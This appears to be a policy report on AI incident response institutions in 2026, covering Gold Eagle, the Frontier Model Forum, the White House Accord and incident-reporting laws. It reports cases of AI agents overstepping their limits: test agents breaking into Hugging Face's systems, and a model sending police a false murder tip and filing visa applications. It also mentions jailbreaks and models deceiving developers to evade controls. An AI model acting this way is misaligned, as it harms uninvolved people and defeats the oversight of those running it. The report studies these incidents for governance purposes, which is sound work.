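While the AI-ISAC stalled, the government created Gold Eagle to deal with the more immediate problem that advanced AI models can find software flaws faster than people can repair them. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered several agencies to set up a clearinghouse, or central exchange, for information about these flaws, and the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July.

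Under the order, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm they are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute patches, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. For example, three AI developers might use their models to examine the same widely used program and find the same ten flaws. Gold Eagle could combine their reports, identify the two flaws attackers are most likely to use and pass those to the program's maintainers.

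It does this through VINCE, the platform at Carnegie Mellon that CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle adds capacity for large numbers of AI-generated reports, and that people who find flaws by traditional methods should keep using VINCE directly.

The government has said little about who belongs to the group. The White House mentioned "open-source software partners" and critical infrastructure companies but named none. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said developers of open-source AI models were taking part, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), but did not name them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) named Anthropic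 as a likely participant.

It was also unclear at first who was in charge. SC Media reported that the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, but Wiley Rein's lawyers wrote in September that all three managed it. CISA probably does much of the technical work, since the reports pass through its platform. In an emergency, companies would need to know more clearly which agency is in charge.

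The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but not how many, and there appear to be no public figures since then on how many have been confirmed or repaired. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but expected the project to help organisations decide what to patch first. Their assessment seems fair, because Gold Eagle can speed up the discovery and ranking of flaws but cannot order anyone to install patches, and installation was the slowest part of the response to Log4j.

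Participation is voluntary, so it depends largely on whether companies trust the government with information about flaws that have no fix yet. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that it was not clear what protection companies would receive. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) quotes a lawyer who warned that reporting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

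Gold Eagle would play only a supporting role in an AI emergency. Wiley Rein's lawyers advise companies to report active incidents through existing channels rather than through Gold Eagle. If a runaway agent were breaking into hospitals through an unknown software flaw, Gold Eagle could help the software's maker confirm it and distribute a patch. It would not identify the agent's operator or ask anyone to switch the agent off.

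### The communications companies' center

In May 2026, large US telecommunications companies formed their own ISAC. The Cyber Express' *US Telecom Giants Launch Private ISAC to Counter AI-Powered Cyberattacks* attributes the move to AI-powered attacks and the risk of espionage. The government had hosted the industry's existing center since 2000, so the new one gives the companies more control over what they share and with whom.

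Telephone companies were already wary of the Cyber Safety Review Board, and they may find it easier to be frank with one another than with officials who could later blame them. The new center also supports Andersen's concern that companies will organise separately if a government design doesn't suit them.

| | AI-ISAC | Gold Eagle | Communications center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Planned, with no known launch | At work since July 2026 | Formed in May 2026 |
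| Who leads it | Homeland Security, with industry's share undecided | Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon | The companies |
| What it circulates | Threats and incidents involving AI | Software flaws, especially those AI finds | Threats to communications networks |
| Who takes part | Undecided | Unnamed AI developers, software groups and infrastructure companies | Large telecommunications companies |

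A private center can start quickly because it does not need several agencies to approve a memo. But it can warn only the companies that join, and it has no legal powers or intelligence of its own. Telephone companies might notice unusual traffic from a runaway agent before anyone else, so an AI center would benefit from a contact in that industry, which it could get without absorbing the telecommunications center.

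### Could a national center help other countries?

Warnings are most useful for finding victims who do not yet know they were attacked. If a center had shared the indicators from the July intrusion as soon as Hugging Face had them, services around the world could have searched their own logs without waiting for OpenAI to reconstruct what happened.

Information-sharing centers can have members in more than one country. FS-ISAC began as an American body and now has members in dozens of countries, because banks in Singapore and New York face many of the same criminals. A US center for AI could also admit foreign companies. They would be more likely to join if its members controlled it than if the Pentagon helped to run it. A Chinese developer would presumably refuse to send the Pentagon a list of unrepaired flaws in its systems, and a European one might hesitate.

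A center without foreign members could also send alerts abroad through FIRST to national response teams, if the labels on the alerts allowed those teams to warn the organisations they serve. The US center would also have to agree in advance with government agencies on what it could send abroad. Otherwise, waiting for clearance might delay an alert while the agents kept moving.

Getting information from abroad to the developer would be harder. The Action Plan describes the AI-ISAC as a service to US infrastructure, yet the first evidence of an American company's runaway agent might come from another country. A foreign hospital's report might have to pass through its national team, a US agency and then the AI-ISAC before it reached the developer. Developers should therefore give foreign response teams a direct emergency contact and use the AI-ISAC to warn everyone else.

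## What does the Frontier Model Forum do, and could it run an emergency response?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit association through which six large American AI companies fund safety research, write guidance and privately share findings about dangerous capabilities and attacks on their models. It is the closest equivalent AI developers have to FIRST. But the companies designed the exchange to make their models safer over months, and the Forum's published accounts of it do not describe how it would help anyone stop a runaway agent overnight.

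### Who pays for the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The founders wanted it to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks.

The Forum's executive director described it as "industry-supported" in testimony to a House subcommittee in June (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations rather than charities. It has allocated more than $10 million to research and testing on AI security.

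The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole declined to recommend particular laws to the subcommittee. But he advised lawmakers to strengthen existing channels instead of "standing up new institutions from scratch", an approach that would suit the Forum.

### What the members agreed to share

At first, the Forum relied on informal briefings to share information. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), the Forum notified researchers at other member companies, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members' experts and lawyers then spent about a year working out what the companies could safely exchange. The resulting agreement, which all the members had signed by 28 March 2025, covers three categories of information.

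| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a frontier model's safety or security, or stop it working as intended | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a frontier model or manipulate it without permission | Likely attackers, their methods, indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, hacking, acting autonomously |

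Suppose Microsoft's researchers find a jailbreak that gets several companies' models to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Microsoft may share it with the Forum's other members but does not have to. If it does, Google can try the jailbreak on its own models and train them to resist it. Google may not use what it learns to make a more popular chatbot, because the agreement permits only nine uses of shared information, all for safety or security. These uses include testing models, improving filters, watching for odd behaviour and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems.

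These limits help protect intellectual property. A company would share less if its rivals could turn its findings into products. The Forum must also ensure that the exchange complies with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Companies discussing a model's weaknesses could easily end up discussing its release date or price.

The agreement does not fit an AI emergency well. Its "threats" are attacks on frontier models, whereas in July the models attacked a company that hosts other people's work. A member that saw a rival's agent breaking into a hospital could probably report it as a capability of concern. But the permitted use called "incident response" covers improving response plans "in advance", and none of the nine permitted uses clearly covers warning the hospital. The agreement itself may be more flexible than the Frontier Model Forum's summary of it, but no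 member would want to have to check that with its lawyers during an attack.

### What the first year produced

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the first year of their information exchange. The Forum also drew on the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A question about how a virus spreads, for example, might come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack. In May, the Forum said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

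The Forum gave no figures in either account, so outsiders can't tell how many findings members exchanged, whether all six contributed, or how quickly anyone fixed a problem as a result. By June 2026, the Forum's public *FMF Information Sharing* page listed only three updates since the agreement began.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published jailbreak would help attackers. But the Forum could publish totals, or how long a member typically takes to fix a problem another member reports, without revealing any jailbreak. Its claims are plausible, since the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but the Forum is describing its own work. The members' experience with jailbreaks is also weak evidence of how they would behave in an emergency.

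### When rivals share readily

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). FDD is a Washington national security think tank.

In the copying method, called distillation, a company sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This can give the company's model much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Meserole warned Congress that the copy does not inherit the original's safeguards. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models, and OpenAI had repeated an earlier accusation against the Chinese firm DeepSeek.

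The three American companies had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Each believed it was a victim, the suspects were outside the group, and stopping the copying would protect their sales. A copier that OpenAI blocks can turn to Anthropic, so a warning from one company is immediately useful to the other. None of them had to admit that its own product had hurt anyone.

In an AI emergency, the company with the most useful information may be the one at fault. If OpenAI had known in July what its agents were doing, warning other members through the Forum would have meant telling its closest competitors that it had lost control of its agents, and they could have repeated this to customers. Members do exchange jailbreaks, which expose their own weaknesses, but a jailbreak that works on everyone's models doesn't make any one company look worse than the others. The April plan is therefore good evidence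 that members will share information to counter a common opponent, but weak evidence that a member would tell the others about its own mistake.

The companies had legal worries even when facing a common opponent. FDD reports that US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law, except for details of a company's business or prices. Evidence of distillation can include both, along with customers' data. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that OpenAI needed no antitrust waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But Meserole had asked Congress in June for clearer guidance on what companies may share, so the Forum's members are probably not all as confident as Lehane.

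### The Forum as an emergency response team

An emergency response team needs more than permission to share information. The table compares six of the team's tasks with what the Forum has described in its accounts of the agreement and in Meserole's testimony. Some arrangements missing from these sources may exist privately.

| Task | Status | What the Forum has described |
|---|---|---|
| Duty contacts | Not publicly documented | A private channel for members, with no mention of anyone on call |
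| Reports from outsiders | Planned for other developers, not publicly documented for victims | A pilot that would start with frontier developers outside the Forum |
| Joint analysis | Present for research, not publicly documented for live incidents | Shared guidance and test datasets |
| Authority to request action | Not publicly documented | Voluntary sharing, with no stated duty to answer a request |
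| Exercises | Not publicly documented | Advice that companies test their own procedures |
| Links to governments | Planned | An intention to explore sharing with governments |

Many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. An American official who suspected that an OpenAI model was involved in an emergency could therefore call OpenAI directly. The Forum would be more useful when the official did not know which developer to call.

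The gaps partly follow from how the Forum thinks about emergencies. In its May brief, it wrote that response is "primarily led by" the affected developer's own teams. It said outside help might come from lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies or industry bodies. It did not list rival developers or the Forum itself.

This approach works only if the developer knows it is affected. In July, OpenAI did not know for a week, so no developer could lead the response during that time. The approach also fails if thieves are running a stolen model, or if an attacker has downloaded an open-weight one, because the developer may be the last to hear about it. Someone has to collect the evidence and ask every likely developer whether they recognise it. Six rivals with a secure channel could do this well, but only if each had staff on call at all hours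 to read messages.

The Forum's lack of authority over its members is a smaller problem. FIRST cannot give its members orders either, but it requires each to supply an emergency number. The Forum could fairly easily ask the same of six companies, though it would be harder to persuade them to give the person who answers the authority to suspend a model.

The Forum's members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are the three largest cloud providers as well as AI developers. Members could therefore cut an agent off from many of the world's rented machines as well as from its model. But several important companies were not members when Meserole testified in June, including Elon Musk's xAI, the chip firm Nvidia, Hugging Face and every Chinese developer, although xAI and Nvidia both signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments in September, as Duball reports in *White House, major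 AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Forum plans to expand first to other frontier developers, which could bring in xAI fairly soon but would not bring in hosting platforms or hospitals.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's members are also planning a separate organisation to set safety standards. The idea became prominent in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, explains that Hassabis based the proposal on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

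Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against the proposed standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that work to create it was under way (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

Nine days later, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, in The Information, reported that the three companies planned to launch the organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 without government oversight. They had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The lack of government oversight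 is an important difference from FINRA, which answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The authority would have four main jobs, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article based on The Information's reporting:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
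- spelling out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises
- certifying independent auditors

The companies had not decided whether the authority would also test models itself, which could duplicate CAISI's work. They expected to leave out Meta and many open-weight developers at first and add them if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared the authority would become a barrier to smaller competitors, who would have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

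The authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, and the September reports left its enforcement powers unclear. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that developers have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They may therefore have to choose auditors before the authority can certify any.

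Even if it opens on time, the authority would not be an emergency response team. Its rules on incident reports could help responders, for example by requiring every developer to describe an agent's behaviour in the same format. But someone would still have to read the reports at night and act on them, and none of the four jobs covers that. An emergency body would also need to include open-weight developers, because their models are the hardest to withdraw.

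Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, argues from the history of financial regulation that organisations like FINRA can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Keeping a list of emergency contacts so that companies can reach one another is a very narrow role, so this objection applies much more to the planned authority than to an industry network that does only that.

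### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

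The companies were partly trying to clear up a week of confusion, described in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. On Wednesday, the NSA urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly supported the NSA. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

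Within three days, the public had heard that the new encryption might have a weakness and that everyone should hurry to adopt it. The advice made sense because the attack announced on Monday was not practical, and the secret weaknesses, an unrelated discovery, affected some of the older encryption already in use. But few outsiders could have worked this out at the time. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and even security experts struggled to judge the danger.

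CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) called the disclosure "messy and confusing". When the article was published on 6 December, neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards.

This episode shows that two fierce competitors can agree on a public message and work closely with a government when the stakes are high, but also that good private contacts do not guarantee a clear public message. It was not an AI emergency, because no AI system was attacking anyone and the companies had time to consult officials. In an emergency, a hospital might have only minutes to decide whether to disconnect its systems, and contradictory warnings would do far more damage.

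The companies did not mention the Forum in their statement, or explain when each learned of the other's discovery. The Forum's agreement probably covered the findings, because the ability to find weaknesses in encryption is a capability of concern, and the members may have used the agreement privately. But the companies mentioned reporting the weaknesses only to the US government, although people in every country rely on the same cryptography. If they reported a runaway agent only to the US government, response teams in other countries, such as Brazil's, might learn about it from the news.

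### Extend the Forum or create a separate body?

Extending the Forum would be quicker than starting again, because its members already have a secure channel and their lawyers have spent a year agreeing on what they can send through it. Meserole argues that building on trusted relationships saves time, and the Conficker Working Group's quick start supports him. The Forum's members would still need to name duty officers, allow the use of shared information during a live incident, and publish an address where victims could report a suspicious agent.

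However, the Forum's principles are a reason not to simply add an emergency line to its existing exchange. The Forum kept the agreement narrow to encourage members to participate, and in its May brief it warned that companies will share less if sharing could trigger a duty to report to regulators. An emergency line would have to include victims and governments, some of whom might later sue or fine the company responsible. If victims and governments could see everything on the exchange, members might stop sending the jailbreaks they now share. The Forum would therefore have to run two channels, with different rules about who could read each.

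A conflict of interest would remain. Suppose a hospital blamed a Google model for an attack and Google denied it. The Forum's staff, whose salaries Google helps to pay, would have to decide whether to alert the other members. They might well make the right decision, but the hospital would have little reason to trust them. Foreign governments might also hesitate to rely on an American business association. A Chinese developer would have another reason to stay away, because three of the Forum's members have agreed to use the Forum to expose Chinese copying.

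A separate coordinator that did not build AI models could handle such disputes more credibly, especially if developers did not provide most of its funding. But it would take longer to set up, and it would start without the developers' trust or their knowledge of the models. The planned standards authority would be poorly suited to this role. It would write companies' safety rules and certify their auditors, so a company that had lost control of an agent might delay asking it for help.

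The most practical arrangement is probably to divide the work between the Forum and an independent coordinator. The Forum could maintain the contacts among developers and organise their technical analysis, while the coordinator took reports from victims and kept governments informed. Even before the coordinator exists, the Forum could name a duty officer at each member company and test whether the officers answer unannounced calls outside working hours.

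## What have developers promised, or been ordered, to do when something goes wrong?

AI developers have promised to keep their models under control, and several governments now require them to report serious incidents. Most of these promises and rules provide for contact only between a company and an authority. A developer could comply with all of them and still have no way to contact a hospital that its AI agents were attacking, or the cloud provider whose machines the agents were using.

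### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). Each promised to set out the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

These promises were mainly about preventing accidents. The companies also agreed to work towards sharing information, and to give details they could not publish to trusted bodies such as their home governments. They did not promise to name an emergency contact or warn victims. These omissions mattered less in 2024, when AI agents could do much less without supervision.

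### The White House Accord

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

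The companies did not set dates for their commitments until December. Stan reports the timetable that the White House announced on 3 December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a schedule for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

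These steps could help in an emergency. For example, a monitoring team might notice a stray agent sooner, and the technical controls might include an automatic shutdown. But none of the steps gives an outsider a number to call or commits the company to answer.

The auditors could test this cheaply by calling a company on a Sunday night, reporting an imaginary runaway agent and recording how long it took to reach someone with the authority to stop it. However, the companies have agreed on when to hire auditors but not on when the auditors must finish their work.

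Some companies that an emergency response would need have also not signed the Accord, including Hugging Face and the cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft.

### An order without a penalty

On 9 October, the leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that reporting incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional" (full statement in Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The statement applies to every AI company, including those that did not sign the Accord. Companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, remedy any harm and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. The task force also expects them to work with the owners of affected systems to prevent a repeat.

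The statement therefore goes further than the December timetable, because it covers how companies should deal with victims as well as officials. The task force demanded "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public" from Anthropic. It also told the company to help the affected organisations and "any harmed Americans". It did not mention people harmed abroad, although some of the affected organisations could be foreign.

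The consequences for a company that ignored the order are less clear. The task force named no penalty and cited no law that would allow it to impose one. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the order as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Most large developers will probably comply anyway, because they need the government's goodwill.

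The task force also did not define "incident". Read literally, the order covers a harmless jailbreak as well as an attack on a power station. A cautious company might report so much that officials miss the urgent cases, while a less cautious one could decide for itself what counts as an incident.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

The order followed a series of disclosures by Anthropic. In July, one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A model that Anthropic was testing had also submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not broken into the department's systems.

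Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. It told the State Department on 8 October and the next day published a report confirming the Philadelphia case.

Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incidents. The false tip went unnoticed for roughly two months or more, and the first visa application for more than four months. Anthropic then took one to two weeks to notify the State Department. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened only this last stage, while better monitoring of the tests could have saved months.

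Even a week can matter to a victim, though. If a false tip names a suspect, detectives could spend that week investigating an innocent person.

The police could hardly have found the source themselves. People send false information to tip lines all the time, and a message from a model may look no different. The State Department had a better chance, because 19 unusual applications in one month might have formed a pattern. But an official who noticed it would still have needed to know which developer to ask.

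Neither case was an emergency, but both were probably control incidents, since NIST, NSA and CISA include unauthorised communication with outsiders in that category. They show how an agent can involve an organisation that has no connection with AI and no reason to suspect it.

### The reporting system under design

The task force is now working on a permanent way for developers to report. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", cybersecurity and biological risks.

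Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, will build the reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, says the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, so the system may depend on the same uncertain authority as the October order.

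An early warning to the Pentagon would help a victim only if someone there passed it on. Suppose a developer reports on a Saturday that its AI agents have stolen passwords from an unidentified company. The official on duty would need permission to send indicators of the theft to cloud providers and foreign response teams that night. If the official could only write a summary for the task force, the victim might hear nothing until Monday.

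The system could also accept reports from victims. This would make it much more useful, because an official could notice when a developer and a victim had reported the same agents. The task force would have to separate urgent cases from routine ones, because developers constantly find new jailbreaks.

### What the federal guidance recommends

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends that developers contact a wider range of parties. Its ten practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting, and the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

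After an incident, an affected company needs to know which passwords to replace and which traces to look for. A government needs to know how far the incident has spread and whether a foreign state might mistake it for an attack. The public needs enough detail for other potential victims to check their own systems.

The agencies recommend that developers "coordinate" with affected parties but only "notify" the government. The distinction is sensible because a victim often has evidence that the developer needs. In July, for example, Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

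The agencies also recommend that developers create channels to receive reports of control incidents and information from affected outsiders, because a developer cannot coordinate with victims it does not know about. This recommendation comes closest to what an operational network needs, since it lets victims contact the developer first. But it sets no response time, so a company could follow it by providing a web form that staff check only on weekdays.

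The agencies also advise developers to rehearse their reporting and agree in advance on how to score an incident's severity. No shared scale exists yet, and the agencies list severity scores as future work.

The practices are voluntary, but the task force's leaders had called notification compulsory in the same month, so a developer's lawyers could reasonably wonder whether the government required it.

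In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance neglects victims and leaves them "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which helps organisations respond to attacks, and so has a commercial interest in victims' needs.

The criticism is largely fair, because a hospital reading the guidance would learn little about what to do if someone else's agent broke in. But the agencies did not forget victims altogether, since the channels for outside reports exist partly for their benefit. The more serious problem is that a victim may not know which developer's channel to use. In July, Hugging Face would have had to contact every likely developer separately, so a single shared address for reports would have been more useful than a dozen good separate ones.

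NIST held a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas for future work, including sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers (organisations that put AI systems into use) and users. The Philadelphia police were none of these when they received the false tip, so this work should also cover bystanders.

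### What the laws require

The rules in this table include legal duties, unlike the Accord and the federal guidance. The exception is the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, except in a test designed to provoke this | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report |
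| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 | Broadly the same events as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act. Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
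| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025 | Cybersecurity incidents above the lowest of four grades, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other companies | Industry regulators and the police for critical infrastructure, provincial internet regulators for most others |

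SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is high enough that an AI agent could shut down a hospital's computers for a day without reaching it, as long as nobody was hurt.

China's measures are much faster but not specific to AI. They could cover an agent breaking into a company's network, but probably not one sending the police a false tip. A separate Chinese rule from 2023 requires companies that offer generative AI to report illegal content to the authorities, but that content has little to do with runaway agents.

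China's measures apply to whoever operates the affected network, so the victim of an incident has to report it even if nobody knows the cause. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act instead put the duty on the developer, which may be the last to find out.

The European Union's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, has a similar rule for victims. Hospitals, energy companies, cloud providers and many other organisations must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. In many EU countries, these reports go to the national emergency response team. The team should reply within 24 hours if it can, offer advice if the victim wants it, and tell any other countries the incident affects.

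Of all these laws, NIS2 would do most to help an operational network, although it was not written for AI. Its reports can reach a team that already knows its counterparts abroad and has the skills to help. New York's reports will instead go to a financial regulator. California's emergency office is used to urgent work, but SB 53 mentions passing reports only to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, not to other developers or victims.

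Some of the AI rules allow for reports from outsiders. California's emergency office must give the public a way to report a critical incident. Companies that sign the EU code agree to tell customers, users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. A victim could use such a channel to reach a developer, but the code sets no deadline for a reply.

### What happened when the rules met the July breach

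California officials said OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. This is unsurprising, since nobody is known to have suffered physical harm and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, perhaps partly because the EU code has broader triggers. Under the code, a serious cybersecurity breach can require a report even if nobody is hurt.

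Neither set of rules could have helped Hugging Face identify the intruder. Under the EU code, the reporting deadline starts when a developer learns its model was involved. OpenAI did not learn this until 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July to report a serious cybersecurity breach. By then, OpenAI had already told Hugging Face and the public.

A rule like China's would have produced an earlier report, because Hugging Face knew about the intrusion by 13 July. But Hugging Face went to law enforcement voluntarily, and doing so did not reveal whose agents were responsible.

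### GovAI's diagnosis

GovAI points out that the public learned about recent AI incidents from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, so GovAI concludes that those laws have important gaps.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because reports under such laws can be confidential, so officials may know about incidents that the public doesn't. The California decision is more convincing, because it shows that a law designed for frontier AI did not require a report on one of the best-known control incidents so far.

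The first two of the brief's seven recommendations would extend reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. These changes would matter most for cases like OpenAI's, which began in an internal test.

The deadline would matter just as much. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered that someone had taken control of a server in the test environment, and the agents entered Hugging Face's systems six days later. If the discovery had triggered a 15-day reporting deadline, OpenAI could have waited until 20 July to report it, while a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July. An official could then have asked why testing had resumed on 7 July, though probably only a specialist would have seen the danger.

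GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. The EU's rules do not currently require these investigations, or routine sharing of the lessons across the industry. Other recommendations would specify which data developers must preserve, require them to plan repairs, and have someone check that the repairs are made. These measures would help most after an emergency, when investigators are trying to prevent another. The brief also suggests trying legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

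The most useful recommendation during an emergency is more reliable attribution, the ability to tell whose agent is responsible. If the agents' traffic had carried a mark identifying OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted the company as soon as it read its logs. The Philadelphia police might likewise have recognised that the false tip came from a model.

Attribution would work less well against people who want to hide. Someone running an open-weight model on private machines could remove the identifying mark, or copy another company's mark to mislead investigators, so a developer would still have to check its own records before accepting responsibility.

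### Turning reports into contact

Reporting duties can support an operational network by making companies disclose incidents they would prefer to keep quiet. They can also ensure that evidence survives and near-misses become known. But a report does not lead to a joint response unless the recipient knows whom to involve and has permission to involve them.

Europe's rules can send reports of the same incident to different authorities. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Dutch hospital. The hospital reports the intrusion to the Dutch authorities under NIS2, while the developer, once it realises what has happened, reports to the EU's AI Office in Brussels. Each office then has only part of the information, much as Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July. Unless the two offices compare their reports quickly, the delay will occur between the authorities instead of between the companies.

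Lawmakers could reduce this risk without creating a new institution. They could require developers to contact identifiable victims before completing the formal report. A short first notice could include the indicators and the name of an on-duty employee who can act. The receiving authority could then forward the notice to national response teams, under a label that protects the company's secrets.

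Even with these changes, laws on frontier developers would not cover many of the companies that responders need. The laws do not require a cloud provider to help trace a stray agent, or a model-hosting platform to look for stolen copies. Someone who has stolen a model will not report it, and a developer in another country may have no duty to answer. In such cases, responders need to contact the cloud provider or platform directly, and they need to have arranged this beforehand.

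## What keeps companies from speaking openly during an emergency?

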